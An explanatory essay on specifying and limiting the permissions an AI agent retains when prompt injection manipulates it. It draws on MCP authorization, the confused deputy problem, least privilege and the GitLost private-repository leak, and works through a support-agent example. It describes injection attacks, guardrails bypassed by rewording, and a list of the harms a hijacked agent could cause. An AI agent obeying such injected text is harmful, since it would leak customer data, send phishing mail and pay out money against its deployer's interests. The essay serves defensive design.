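# Specifying the permissions an AI agent keeps when it is manipulated

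## What a manipulated agent can still do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the model's context, executes the tool calls the model writes, and may restrict them. An agent reaches an outside service through a tool integration, which is a connection that comes with a credential. The credential is a key, password or token that the service accepts as proof that the request is authorized.

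An attacker who gets an agent to follow the wrong instructions can use whatever the agent could already use. The agent's credentials still work, so the damage depends mostly on what they give access to. An agent's retained authority is the authority it still has while following an attacker's instructions. A designer can specify and limit this authority in advance, without knowing how often the manipulation will succeed.

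A hypothetical customer-support agent at an online shop reads incoming tickets, which anyone can send. It can read the shop's 40,000 customer records, issue up to 500 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and send email to any address. The payment service enforces both refund limits. All other rules about what the agent should or should not do are in a page of written instructions that the harness gives the model.

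### From a ticket to a refund

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness combines the shop's instructions, a description of the tools, and the customer's ticket into one long text. The model reads this text and writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments (here, the refund tool, an order number, and $60). The call is just text, and no money moves until the harness executes it.

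Many harnesses send such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which servers offer tools and data to agents. MCP's term for the harness is "host", and Model Context Protocol names Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples. The call is short. The sample request that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with its July 2026 version contains a tool name ("search"), an argument ("otters"), the protocol version and the name of the client program. It does not include the model's reason for making the call. In a sample from Arcade, a company that sells tool infrastructure for agents, the request also has a header line with a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The harness can add that line itself, so the model never has to handle the token.

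The request then reaches a tool server, which checks it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes guidance on the protocol, an authorization server issues the token and determines who the caller is and what access they have been granted, while the tool server checks whether the token is valid there and whether its own policy allows the call. The target service behind the tool server, in this case the payment company, requires its own credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the tool server from passing on the token it received from the client and requires it to use a separate one issued for the target service.

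The harness holds a token for the tool server, the tool server holds a key for the payment service, and the payment service makes the last check. The customer holds no credential for the payment service. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes the typical chain as longer, with several clients, servers and authorization servers that may belong to different organisations.

The credential a tool server uses is often coarse-grained. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) examined the official tool servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe under an earlier version of the protocol and found that the operator configured each with a single token or secret key. *Why MCP security is different* (Schneider) adds that MCP does not by itself carry the user's identity from the host to the tool server, so the server may act without being able to identify whose request it is serving.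 The client name in the July 2026 sample does not solve this, because it identifies a program rather than a person.

### Prompt injection

Now a different ticket arrives that also complains about a broken lamp, but then states, in the tone of an internal notice, that the support team is testing its export function and the agent should email the latest customer records to an address it provides. This is prompt injection, text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in something the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software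 to approve it.

He says this works because a language model has no separate place for instructions and for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can use parameterised queries, which prevent the engine from interpreting a customer's input as a command, whatever the customer types. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main mechanism behind indirect prompt injection.

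After reading the malicious ticket, the model writes a well-formed call to the email tool, and the harness attaches the usual token. The tool server verifies that the token is genuine, was meant for this server, and covers sending email. The mail service then accepts the tool server's key and sends the message. All of these checks concern identity or permission, and they pass correctly because the shop gave this agent permission to email any address. Nothing in the request shows that a stranger's ticket prompted it, so no server could have refused it on that ground.

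The Model Context Protocol specification warns that someone who steals a token can make "requests that appear legitimate to resource servers". Requests caused by prompt injection are even harder to notice, because they come from the right program on the right machine. Monitoring for unfamiliar network addresses will not detect them, but a sudden burst of refunds or record look-ups would still show up in a log.

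David C equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. This is best read as an upper bound, because the attacker has to work through a model that may refuse or get the request wrong, and harness rules may block some calls. It still seems like the right starting point for design, since a designer who assumes less damage is already counting on the model to resist.

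### The confused deputy

This pattern is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier, with inessential details changed.

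Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

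Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the staff added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

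Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, when it could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose one, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics file, and a file name alone would not be enough to open either.

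The support agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the shop, while the particulars (which order, which address) come from whoever wrote the ticket. It is worse off than the compiler because whoever wrote the ticket may also influence which tools it calls, in what order and how often, whereas Tymshare's customer could supply only a file name. The compiler was also ordinary code that a programmer could repair, whereas David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", for which designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot remove the flaw. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

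Capabilities would help an agent too, though probably less than they would have helped the compiler. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, concede that a program with separate keys can still be a confused deputy unless it keeps track of the purpose for which it received each key. Ordinary code can do this by storing the keys in separate variables, but a model that receives instructions and tickets as one stream of tokens can't be relied on to do the equivalent, so software outside the model has to match each key to its purpose.

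The Model Context Protocol's own documents use "confused deputy" more narrowly. *Security Best Practices* applies the term to a proxy server between agents and a third-party service. The companion document on authorization describes how an attacker with a stolen authorization code can obtain an access token in this setup without the user's consent. The attack does not depend on a language model misreading anything.

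### Least privilege and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the usual statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. For example, an agent that only tells customers when their parcels will arrive needs to read orders but doesn't need a refund tool.

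Tymshare's licence covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file in it. A narrower licence would have protected the billing records, but as Hardy points out, a customer could still have typed (SYSX)STAT and overwritten the statistics. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do without making it harder to confuse. How much it limits the damage depends largely on what counts as "the job". The support agent may need every tool it has and thousands of records over a month, but only one customer's record, one refund and one email address for a single ticket about a lamp.

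Miller and his co-authors describe ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. It applies to any request a program makes, and the request doesn't show which grant it relies on. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Their technical example is the Unix command for opening a file. The program gives a file name but no credential, and whether the attempt succeeds depends on who is running the program.

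A tool integration with a single static key comes close to ambient authority. The model names a tool and an amount, and the integration attaches the same key to every refund request, whether the refund is based on a photograph of a broken lamp or on text that an attacker wrote. The authority isn't strictly ambient, because each request carries a credential, but the model didn't select that credential and it has no connection to the particular ticket.

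### Permission and authority

An agent's permissions are the operations the system directly allows it to perform, while its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs, people and agents. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates this distinction with a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but still has no permission to, and neither of them has broken the system's rules. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms.

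Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle asks for the least permission or the least authority, and they considered the difference enormous. They compare, for example, two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as text. To turn those names into files, it must be able to open anything the user can open, so its authority cannot be kept small. The command "cat", in the form they discuss, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, and it needs no authority beyond those two files.

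A list of the support agent's permissions can look reassuring but leave out much of what the agent can do. The agent has no permission to change the email address on a customer's account, but it can write to a colleague in the accounts team, from the shop's own domain, and ask for the change. If the colleague makes the change, the agent had the authority to bring it about.

Authority is therefore harder to determine, since it depends on how other programs and people behave. Miller and Shapiro settle for a bound. An analyst can assume that every program does the worst its permissions allow, which gives a safe but loose bound, or can take the known behaviour of some programs into account and get a tighter one. An analysis of retained authority should combine the two approaches. It should assume the worst of the agent, because the attacker has taken over its behaviour, but it can rely on the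 payment service to refuse a $201 refund, because that service is ordinary code that the ticket does not reach.

### Four kinds of compromise

The word "compromise" covers several events that have little in common when it comes to permissions. Xu and colleagues sort threats by whether they arise inside the agent, come from an outside adversary, or arise from the agent's interactions with tools and other agents. But someone setting permissions needs to know which parts of the system the attacker controls.

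An attacker who misleads the model controls only some text, and the harness still works as its developers built it. If the harness allows email only to the customer who opened the ticket, that rule still holds. The check compares two addresses, so an argument for making an exception has no effect on it.

When a tool or tool server is malicious, the attacker also controls a program that holds a credential. According to Schneider, the operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at will or on a timer, without any action by the victim. The model reads those descriptions, so they can carry an injection. But the server can also do harm without influencing the model. A malicious email server could copy every message that passes through it and send its own messages while the agent is idle. Harness rules limit what the agent sends to such a server, but not what the server does next.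 The MCP specification limits the spread somewhat by requiring tool servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them. A token that the harness gives to a malicious server should therefore be useless at a legitimate one, provided the legitimate server checks.

An attacker who takes over the harness or the host machine can read the stored tokens, delete the rules and write tool calls without going through the model. A malicious tool server may give an attacker this control from the start. As the Easy Sec Blog points out, a tool server that the client launches on the user's computer runs with the user's permissions and can reach files, keys and tokens. Miller and Shapiro made the same complaint about Solitaire, which can read all of its user's email although it needs only a window and perhaps a saved game.

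Finally, an attacker who steals a credential can call the service from anywhere, without going through the model or the harness. The limits enforced by the service still apply, and the stolen token stops working when it expires or someone revokes it. This is why the MCP specification recommends short-lived tokens.

| What happened | Written instructions to the model | Harness rules | Limits at the target service |
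|---|---|---|---|
| The model is misled | Unreliable | Hold | Hold |
| A tool server is malicious | Unreliable, and irrelevant to what the server does itself | Hold for the agent's calls, not for the server's own actions | Hold |
| The harness or host is in the attacker's hands | No effect | No effect | Hold |
| A thief has the credential | No effect | No effect | Hold |

The limits in the last column hold only under certain conditions. Somebody must have set a limit, and the key must not carry the right to change it. An attacker using a payment key with administrator rights could raise that key's cap. The target service must also be trustworthy, which matters when the same company runs both the service and the tool server. Still, these are the only limits that hold when every layer above the service is compromised. Harness rules remain useful because they hold when the model is misled, and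 an attacker can mislead the model just by sending a ticket.

### What an attacker could do with the support agent

Suppose the attacker can send tickets and has no other access, and suppose the manipulation works. The agent could then:

- open any customer record, whether or not it has to do with the ticket, and carry on until it has read them all;
- email what it has read to an address of the attacker's choice;
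- issue refunds that the shop does not owe, each within the limit, up to the hourly ceiling and then again in the next hour;
- write to customers from the shop's real address, with correct details of their orders, and ask for their card numbers;
- write to the shop's staff and ask them for things that the agent has no permission to do;
- email the support address itself, so that the attacker's instructions come back as a new ticket.

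Several of these depend on a combination of tools. An agent that could read records but had no way to send anything out would leak much less. If an agent could send email but had no access to records, an attacker could still use it for spam, but the spam would be fairly generic. If the payment service returns money only to the card that paid, the attacker needs accomplices with real orders to profit from refunds. Without them, the refunds cost the shop money but don't benefit the attacker.

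The agent cannot delete a record or issue a single refund of $201 by itself, however persuasive the ticket. But refunds are the only one of its three powers with a limit outside the model. How many records it reads for one ticket and whom it writes to depend entirely on the page of instructions.

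## Why tool integrations leave an agent's authority unstated

When the shop in the example connected its agent to the customer database, it used an available key that could read all 40,000 customer records. The shop never decided that the agent should have that much access to handle a complaint about a lamp. The setup didn't require anyone to specify which records the agent should be able to read for a given ticket, so nobody did. Integrations end up like this for several reasons, all of which can apply to a single deployment.

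### Access decided at setup

A developer who connects a tool usually makes the access decision once, before the agent has received a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this front-loaded authorization. Someone approves a broad tool or account, and the approval covers everything the agent later does with it. People do much the same when they let an ordinary app use their calendar through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. An ordinary app's calls are fairly predictable, but an agent chooses its calls as it works, so the person who consents can't know the sequence in advance.

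OAuth expresses permissions as scopes, which define the operations and resources a token is valid for. A scope is often as short as "email.send", which doesn't specify the recipient, the task, or when the task ends. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for one specific transaction, so narrower grants are technically possible. But somebody still has to turn "deal with this ticket" into a machine-readable request, and at setup nobody knows which order the ticket will be about.

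*GitInject* (2026) reports that agents in the automated pipelines that test and publish software inherit their privileges from the surrounding workflow. They hold a token for the code repository, can post public comments and run shell commands, and in some configurations can start further workflows. They also read text from outside contributors and anonymous users, and their privileges are the same when they read that text as when they read a maintainer's note.

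### Borrowed identity

An agent has to act under some account, and using an existing one is often quickest. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures indicating that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. The others run agents on shared keys (45.6%) or on people's credentials.

An agent that runs under a person's account has that person's authority. The person received that authority for their job, perhaps over many years, and no one reviewed it with an agent in mind. If a manager at the shop built the support agent under her own login, the agent might be able to open the payroll files.

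Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, may work this way by default. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says that a tool's connection uses the creator's own credentials unless someone changes the setting. A colleague with fewer rights could then reach the creator's mail and files by chatting with the agent, and so could an attacker whose text the agent reads. He says that controls exist to contain this, but organisations have to switch them on. This is his description, not Microsoft's, and BeyondTrust sells products for controlling privileged access. If he is right, the default closely reproduces the problem with Hardy's compiler, with the agent's creator in the place of the Tymshare staff.

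Microsoft says in its general guidance on agent identity that teams often can't tell whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's delegated access, or a mixture of the two. After an incident, the logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorized the call or under what role.

An agent that uses the current user's account instead of the creator's can't exceed the rights of the person it is serving. It can still use all of those rights, though, and most people have far more than any one request requires.

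### One login for a whole server

The Model Context Protocol handles authorization mainly at the server level. Its token rules prevent a login at one server from working at another, but they don't separate access to the tools behind a single server.

The Agentic AI Foundation's guidance leaves that separation to the tool server, which applies its own policy to each call. An operator can therefore let a token look up orders but not issue refunds. If the operator writes no such policy, one login gives the agent access to every tool on the server, and its authority changes whenever tools are added or removed.

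Otsuka and his co-authors rate the protocol as only a partial answer to agent identity, because identity is out of its scope by design. They acknowledge that it has added support for OAuth 2.1, but object that OAuth doesn't map scopes to what an agent can do. Their assessment dates from April 2026, three months before the protocol's July version. The omission is defensible, since a protocol that connects agents to every kind of service can't specify which operations are dangerous at each. But an operator can therefore follow the protocol and still leave an agent's authority undefined.

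GitHub's MCP server groups tools into sets, such as one for repositories and one for project boards. In GitHub's product for running agents, a user can store a token under a special name, and the software then uses it automatically for all the GitHub toolsets, according to GitHub's *Authentication (Projects)*. The same page recommends separate tokens for reading and writing project boards, following the principle of least privilege. This narrower arrangement requires the user to create two tokens and reference each explicitly, instead of storing a single token that needs no reference.

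### Grants that last and roles that grow

Microsoft describes a common pattern. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. When the job expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the agent needs write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant broad administrator roles to get a pilot project working and never revisit them. Temporary access also becomes permanent if it has no expiry mechanism.

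An agent's authority can also grow without a change to its role, which Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a payment tool, or a tool server may change the descriptions of its tools. Either change lets the agent do more without any new code being deployed, so a team that reviews only code changes would miss it.

A token may also outlast the task it was issued for, or still cover the user's old instructions after they have changed. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call can be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. An expiry time helps only partly, because the task rarely ends exactly when the token expires.

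GitHub changed its product partly for this reason. Developers who used its default Copilot model in agent workflows normally had to create a personal access token, a credential tied to a user's account, and store it in the repository. Since June 2026 they have been able to use the built-in token that GitHub already supplied to every automated run. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) says this removes the operational and security risks of managing long-lived tokens at scale.

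### Tools reviewed one at a time

Suppose the shop's security team examines each tool separately. The record look-up tool can't change anything, and the email tool only sends text. Each seems acceptable, but together they let the agent send the whole customer database to a stranger.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each integration may look low-risk, but the agent can combine data across all four and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases. A database might block queries for one employee's salary but allow queries for totals, so a user can work out the salary by requesting the total with and without that employee. They argue that the same principle applies to agents that combine many tools, but that the usual defences, such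 as auditing queries or adding noise to the answers, don't transfer well. They list limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems in the field.

The most dangerous combination for a manipulated agent is probably what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner in which an issue (a public message on a project's page) led an agent to disclose private information about its user. GitHub's official MCP server provided all three parts of the trifecta by itself, so reviewing integrations one by one is not enough, and the review also has to cover combinations of individual tools.

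Some further evidence suggests that combinations of permissions matter more than single excessive ones. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) mark which security principles were violated in each of eleven attacks on agents. They mark fewer than half as violations of least privilege and most as failures to control where information flows. They chose the eleven to illustrate different weaknesses, so the proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general.

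### No fixed program to analyse

Christodorescu and colleagues also offer a deeper explanation: the usual method for deciding on permissions does not work for agents. On an Android phone, an app's developer picks the permissions it needs from a list that the operating system's makers wrote. The app generally has one purpose, and an analyst can read its code, find out why it requests camera access, and judge whether its stated function requires that.

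A general-purpose agent has no equivalent code. It receives each task in ordinary language and in effect writes a new program for it. No app developer knows in advance what the agent is for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for software projects. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and deny it everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. No one could have written this policy before the user typed the request.

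The user then asks the same agent to summarize issue 745, so the agent no longer needs write access. The harness could erase the agent's context and work out a new policy from scratch, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it must revise the policy while the context contains text from outsiders. The issue might also refer to a second issue that a good summary should mention. Following that reference is useful, but it works the same way as prompt injection, in that the agent reads something and adjusts its task. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference is where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

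The argument is convincing for agents that will do anything a user types, but weaker for the support agent, which has one job and an identifiable deployer. The shop can predict that no ticket will require 40,000 records, even though it can't predict which order the next ticket will concern. Surapani and colleagues treat deployers as a separate layer of authority, responsible for choosing tools, setting policies and issuing credentials. The lack of a fixed program explains why the shop can't state exact permissions for each ticket in advance, but not why it states no outer limit.

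### Authority drift

Surapani and colleagues call many of these failures authority drift, in which the permission that takes effect at the tool becomes broader, less attributable or less time-bound than the authority someone granted at the start of the task.

A single refund by the support agent can show all three changes. The customer asked about one order, but the agent's credential works for any order. The payment company sees the shop's key and can't tell which ticket led to the request. The credential still works after staff close the ticket.

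Drift is worse when agents pass work to each other. Surapani and colleagues constructed an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. Delegation should narrow authority at each step, but the first agent did not mention that its own task was only to read.

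The concept comes from a narrative review of 89 sources, which does not measure how often drift happens. Showing that authority has drifted requires knowing where it started, but users often give agents instructions no more precise than "triage these tickets". An investigator then can't tell whether the agent's authority widened or was too wide from the start. Surapani and colleagues recognise this gap and propose an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation that a task permits.

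### A private repository made public

A 2026 incident seems to be of the latter kind. GitHub Agentic Workflows combines an AI agent with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. Teams describe the job in an ordinary text file, and GitHub's software compiles it into an Actions file.

On 6 July 2026 Sasi Levi of Noma Labs, the research group of a company that sells security products for agents, published *GitLost*, which describes an attack on this product. The workflow it describes started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

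The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, which required no special access. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched a README file from the public repository and another from a private one, then posted the contents in a comment that anyone could read. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi reports that they failed when the researchers varied their wording. The researchers appear to have run this demonstration on their own repositories.

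The workflow's configuration allowed the agent to read the private repository and post a public comment, and the agent did both. GitHub states that agent jobs have read-only access by default and that separate jobs validate and carry out any configured writes. Those are sensible precautions, but here the harmful step was reading the private repository, and posting a comment was the workflow's normal output.

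GitHub's documentation indicates roughly where the read access came from. Every workflow run automatically receives a default token that covers only the repository it runs in, according to GitHub's *Token Reference*. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that the agent's GitHub tools can read the current repository and all public ones by default. For the agent to reach other private repositories, a user must configure a personal access token with access to them, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The *Token Reference* also describes an alternative, a token from a registered GitHub App. So GitHub did not give the agent this authority by default, and somebody with access to the private repository had to create or configure another credential.

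The record of that grant is hard to find. The workflow file contains the trigger and the tools, but a personal access token's reach is defined in the token's own settings. The file doesn't even have to mention the token, because the compiler automatically inserts the specially named token described earlier, which GitHub calls a "magic secret". If that token is missing, the software looks for a more general one, and if that is missing too, it uses the default token.

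Two repositories can therefore contain identical workflow files but give their agents very different authority. An administrator who stores a broad token for one workflow may also expand the authority of others that use the GitHub tools, and a colleague who compares the old and new files would see no change. It is unclear whether Noma's test relied on the magic secret, but anyone reviewing such a workflow has to check the stored tokens and what each can access, as well as the file.

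Observers disagree about whose failure this was. Noma calls it a vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats it as a mistake in the workflow's setup. The second reading is right about who granted the access, but it is a little unfair to whoever did the setup, because the product lets users grant access that the workflow file does not show.

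GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before the disclosure, explains that everything in an Actions job shares one trust domain by default, and that a manipulated agent with unrestricted access could read secrets and contact arbitrary hosts. To limit this risk, GitHub compiled explicit constraints on permissions, outputs and network access into each workflow. It also tells workflow authors to review permissions and generated files before deployment. In June, GitHub decided to accept the built-in token in place of a personal access token, but this would probably not have prevented the leak. The built-in token covers only one repository, so a team that wants its agent to read others still has to add a credential.

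Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added it and did not respond to questions from The Register. But Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, reports that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure. Both could be true if the update came after The Next Web's report.

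### Actual and approved access

Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, presents a survey on how far agents' access exceeds what their organisations approved. The respondents were 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in software development. They answered online between 26 May and 3 June 2026. 1Password sells tools for managing the access of people and agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

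According to the survey, agents at 41% of organisations reach data that nobody approved for them. Across the data categories it covered, agents reach about twice as much as they are approved to. Among developers, 40% give agents access that continues after the task is complete. An IT operations executive described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which led to inaccurate reports that took a while to trace. 1Password separately reports that 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access.

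These figures measure what employees believe. 1Password did not inspect any permissions, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents are accessing. In the same survey, 71% of respondents said they could not fully see which agents use which credentials, and a third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other non-human accounts their company used. People with so little information can't estimate the ratio with much accuracy, so it could be higher or lower than two to one.

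This uncertainty suggests that the organisations have not written down what their agents may reach, because if they had, they could compare that record with their logs. Many respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for an agent's actions, and 65% thought their company holds the wrong person accountable. Jason Meller, an executive at 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that responsibility belongs to whoever authorized the access. That is reasonable, but it requires a way to find out who authorized it.

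### Why people grant broad access anyway

Broad grants have advantages. Atwell writes that an agent's value is "tightly correlated" with what it may access, and Surapani and colleagues agree that agents are useful because they can act flexibly. A support agent with access to only one order would fail when a customer writes about two, or when someone asks about a gift that a relative bought. Each time, a person has to do work that the shop wanted to automate. Christodorescu and colleagues describe every agent policy as a trade-off between performance and restriction.

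Narrow and short-lived access also breaks more often. In the 1Password survey, 38% of respondents said their company had experienced outages or delays because of problems with the credentials of non-human accounts, such as expiry or revocation. One respondent's company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. In the same survey, 27% reported a security incident or breach involving non-human accounts with too many privileges. An outage may do much less harm than a breach, but a developer who has to keep a service running will notice the outages first.

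Strict controls can also backfire. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who must confirm too many actions start to approve them mechanically, or tick a box to save their approval. If registering an agent takes too much effort, employees build agents without telling anyone, and the organisation has no record of them. Meller similarly concludes that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing", based on twenty years of security tools that relied on people slowing down.

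These are good reasons to give an agent more access than its next task needs, but they don't justify leaving that access unrecorded. The shop could accept the risk of letting its agent read any customer's record, because customers often write from a different address, and write down the decision, the reason for it, and who made it. It could also cap the number of records per ticket at twenty, which would inconvenience almost no one.

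## Measuring how much authority an agent has

A cap of twenty records per ticket is easy to write down, but to judge whether it is worth the inconvenience, the shop has to know how much harm its agent could do without one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers that came out in August, defines three quantities for estimating this:

- The reachable surface covers which data and systems are open to the agent, what actions are available to it, and where it can send information.
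- The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible after security controls have taken effect.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another, independent decision.

OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare outgoing messages, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can't send one by itself. But the agent has already read the record by then, and the data might still leave by another permitted path, so the blast radius may be larger than the approval step suggests.

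Other authors define "blast radius" differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, describes approaches that define it as every resource a subject can reach in a graph of permissions. This definition is closer to OpenAI's reachable surface and does not include an hourly limit, so two vendors' figures for "blast radius" may not be comparable.

### The support agent's worst case

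The support agent's reachable surface is all 40,000 customer records, the refund tool, and every email address in the world. Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius, and here those are the payment service's two refund limits, which allow $100,000 in refunds an hour. The total then depends on how long the agent keeps its access. If the shop takes three hours to notice the attack and revoke the credentials, the refunds can reach

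500 × $200 × 3 = $300,000.

In the same three hours, the agent can disclose all 40,000 records. That requires just under four look-ups a second, a low rate for a database.

No step in the agent's work needs anyone else's decision, so its maximum completed effect equals its blast radius. Suppose a supervisor has to approve every refund above $50. The agent could still pay out 500 × $50 × 3 = $75,000 without asking anyone. The threshold limits each refund, but the total also depends on the hourly cap and how quickly the shop reacts.

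Security teams have started to measure that reaction time. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who call it "attack surface minutes", the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. For the support agent, this is 180 minutes. Reducing it wouldn't reduce the possible loss in proportion, because the hourly cap doesn't spread the refunds over the hour. An agent that works fast could issue all 500 in the first ten minutes, so a shop that reacted within ten minutes could still lose $100,000. If the payment service resets its count on the clock hour, a three-hour attack can also span parts of four clock hours, which raises the possible loss to $400,000.

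To limit the exposure to three hours, the shop has to both stop the agent and revoke its authority. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Neither operation can recall an email the agent has already sent.

These sums are rough, and the harms can't be added together. Some of the agent's powers have no obvious figure, such as writing to customers from the shop's real address to ask for their card numbers. The three quantities also leave out how easily an attacker can reach the agent. In Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, the first question about any proposed agent is what untrusted content it takes in, and the agent-specific risk is near zero if it takes in none. The support agent does take in untrusted content, because it reads tickets from anyone.

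### Finding the smallest group that can act

OpenAI's guide defines its quantities but doesn't explain how to calculate them. The calculation is manageable for an agent with three tools but much harder for a coding agent that can run arbitrary commands, can start other agents, and asks for approval only under some settings.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal method for measuring an agent's authority. The method begins with a declared list of outcomes, and each entry specifies a target, the conditions, and what counts as completion. For example, a payment that reaches a client's account is an outcome, whereas requesting or approving the payment only contributes to one.

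The next step is to find which participants can bring about each outcome. The paper calls these participants principals, meaning entities that receive authority and to which people can attribute its use. A principal can be a person or a language model. Software that applies fixed rules, such as a sandbox, is part of the system's configuration and doesn't count as a principal.

For each outcome, the analyst looks for minimal groups of principals. A group is minimal if it can bring about the outcome but could not do so if any one member were removed. Agents may start and stop while a system runs, so the analyst collects the minimal groups from every state the configuration allows.

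Three measures follow from these groups. Let N be the number of outcomes on the list and R the number that the configuration can bring about.

- System Authority = R / N.
- Authority Separation = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_R) / R, where each m is the size of the smallest group that can bring about that outcome.
- Principal Authority of a participant p = (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/d_N) / N, where each d is the size of the smallest minimal group that includes p. If no minimal group for an outcome includes p, the term is zero.

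The paper illustrates these ideas with three versions of a bank that may owe a client compensation. In version A, the case handler has no access to payments. In version B, the handler can pay directly. In version C, the handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer has to approve it. If the payment is the only outcome on the list, the measures give the following results.

| Version | Minimal groups | System Authority | Authority Separation | Handler's Principal Authority | Reviewer's Principal Authority |
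|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | undefined | 0 | no reviewer |
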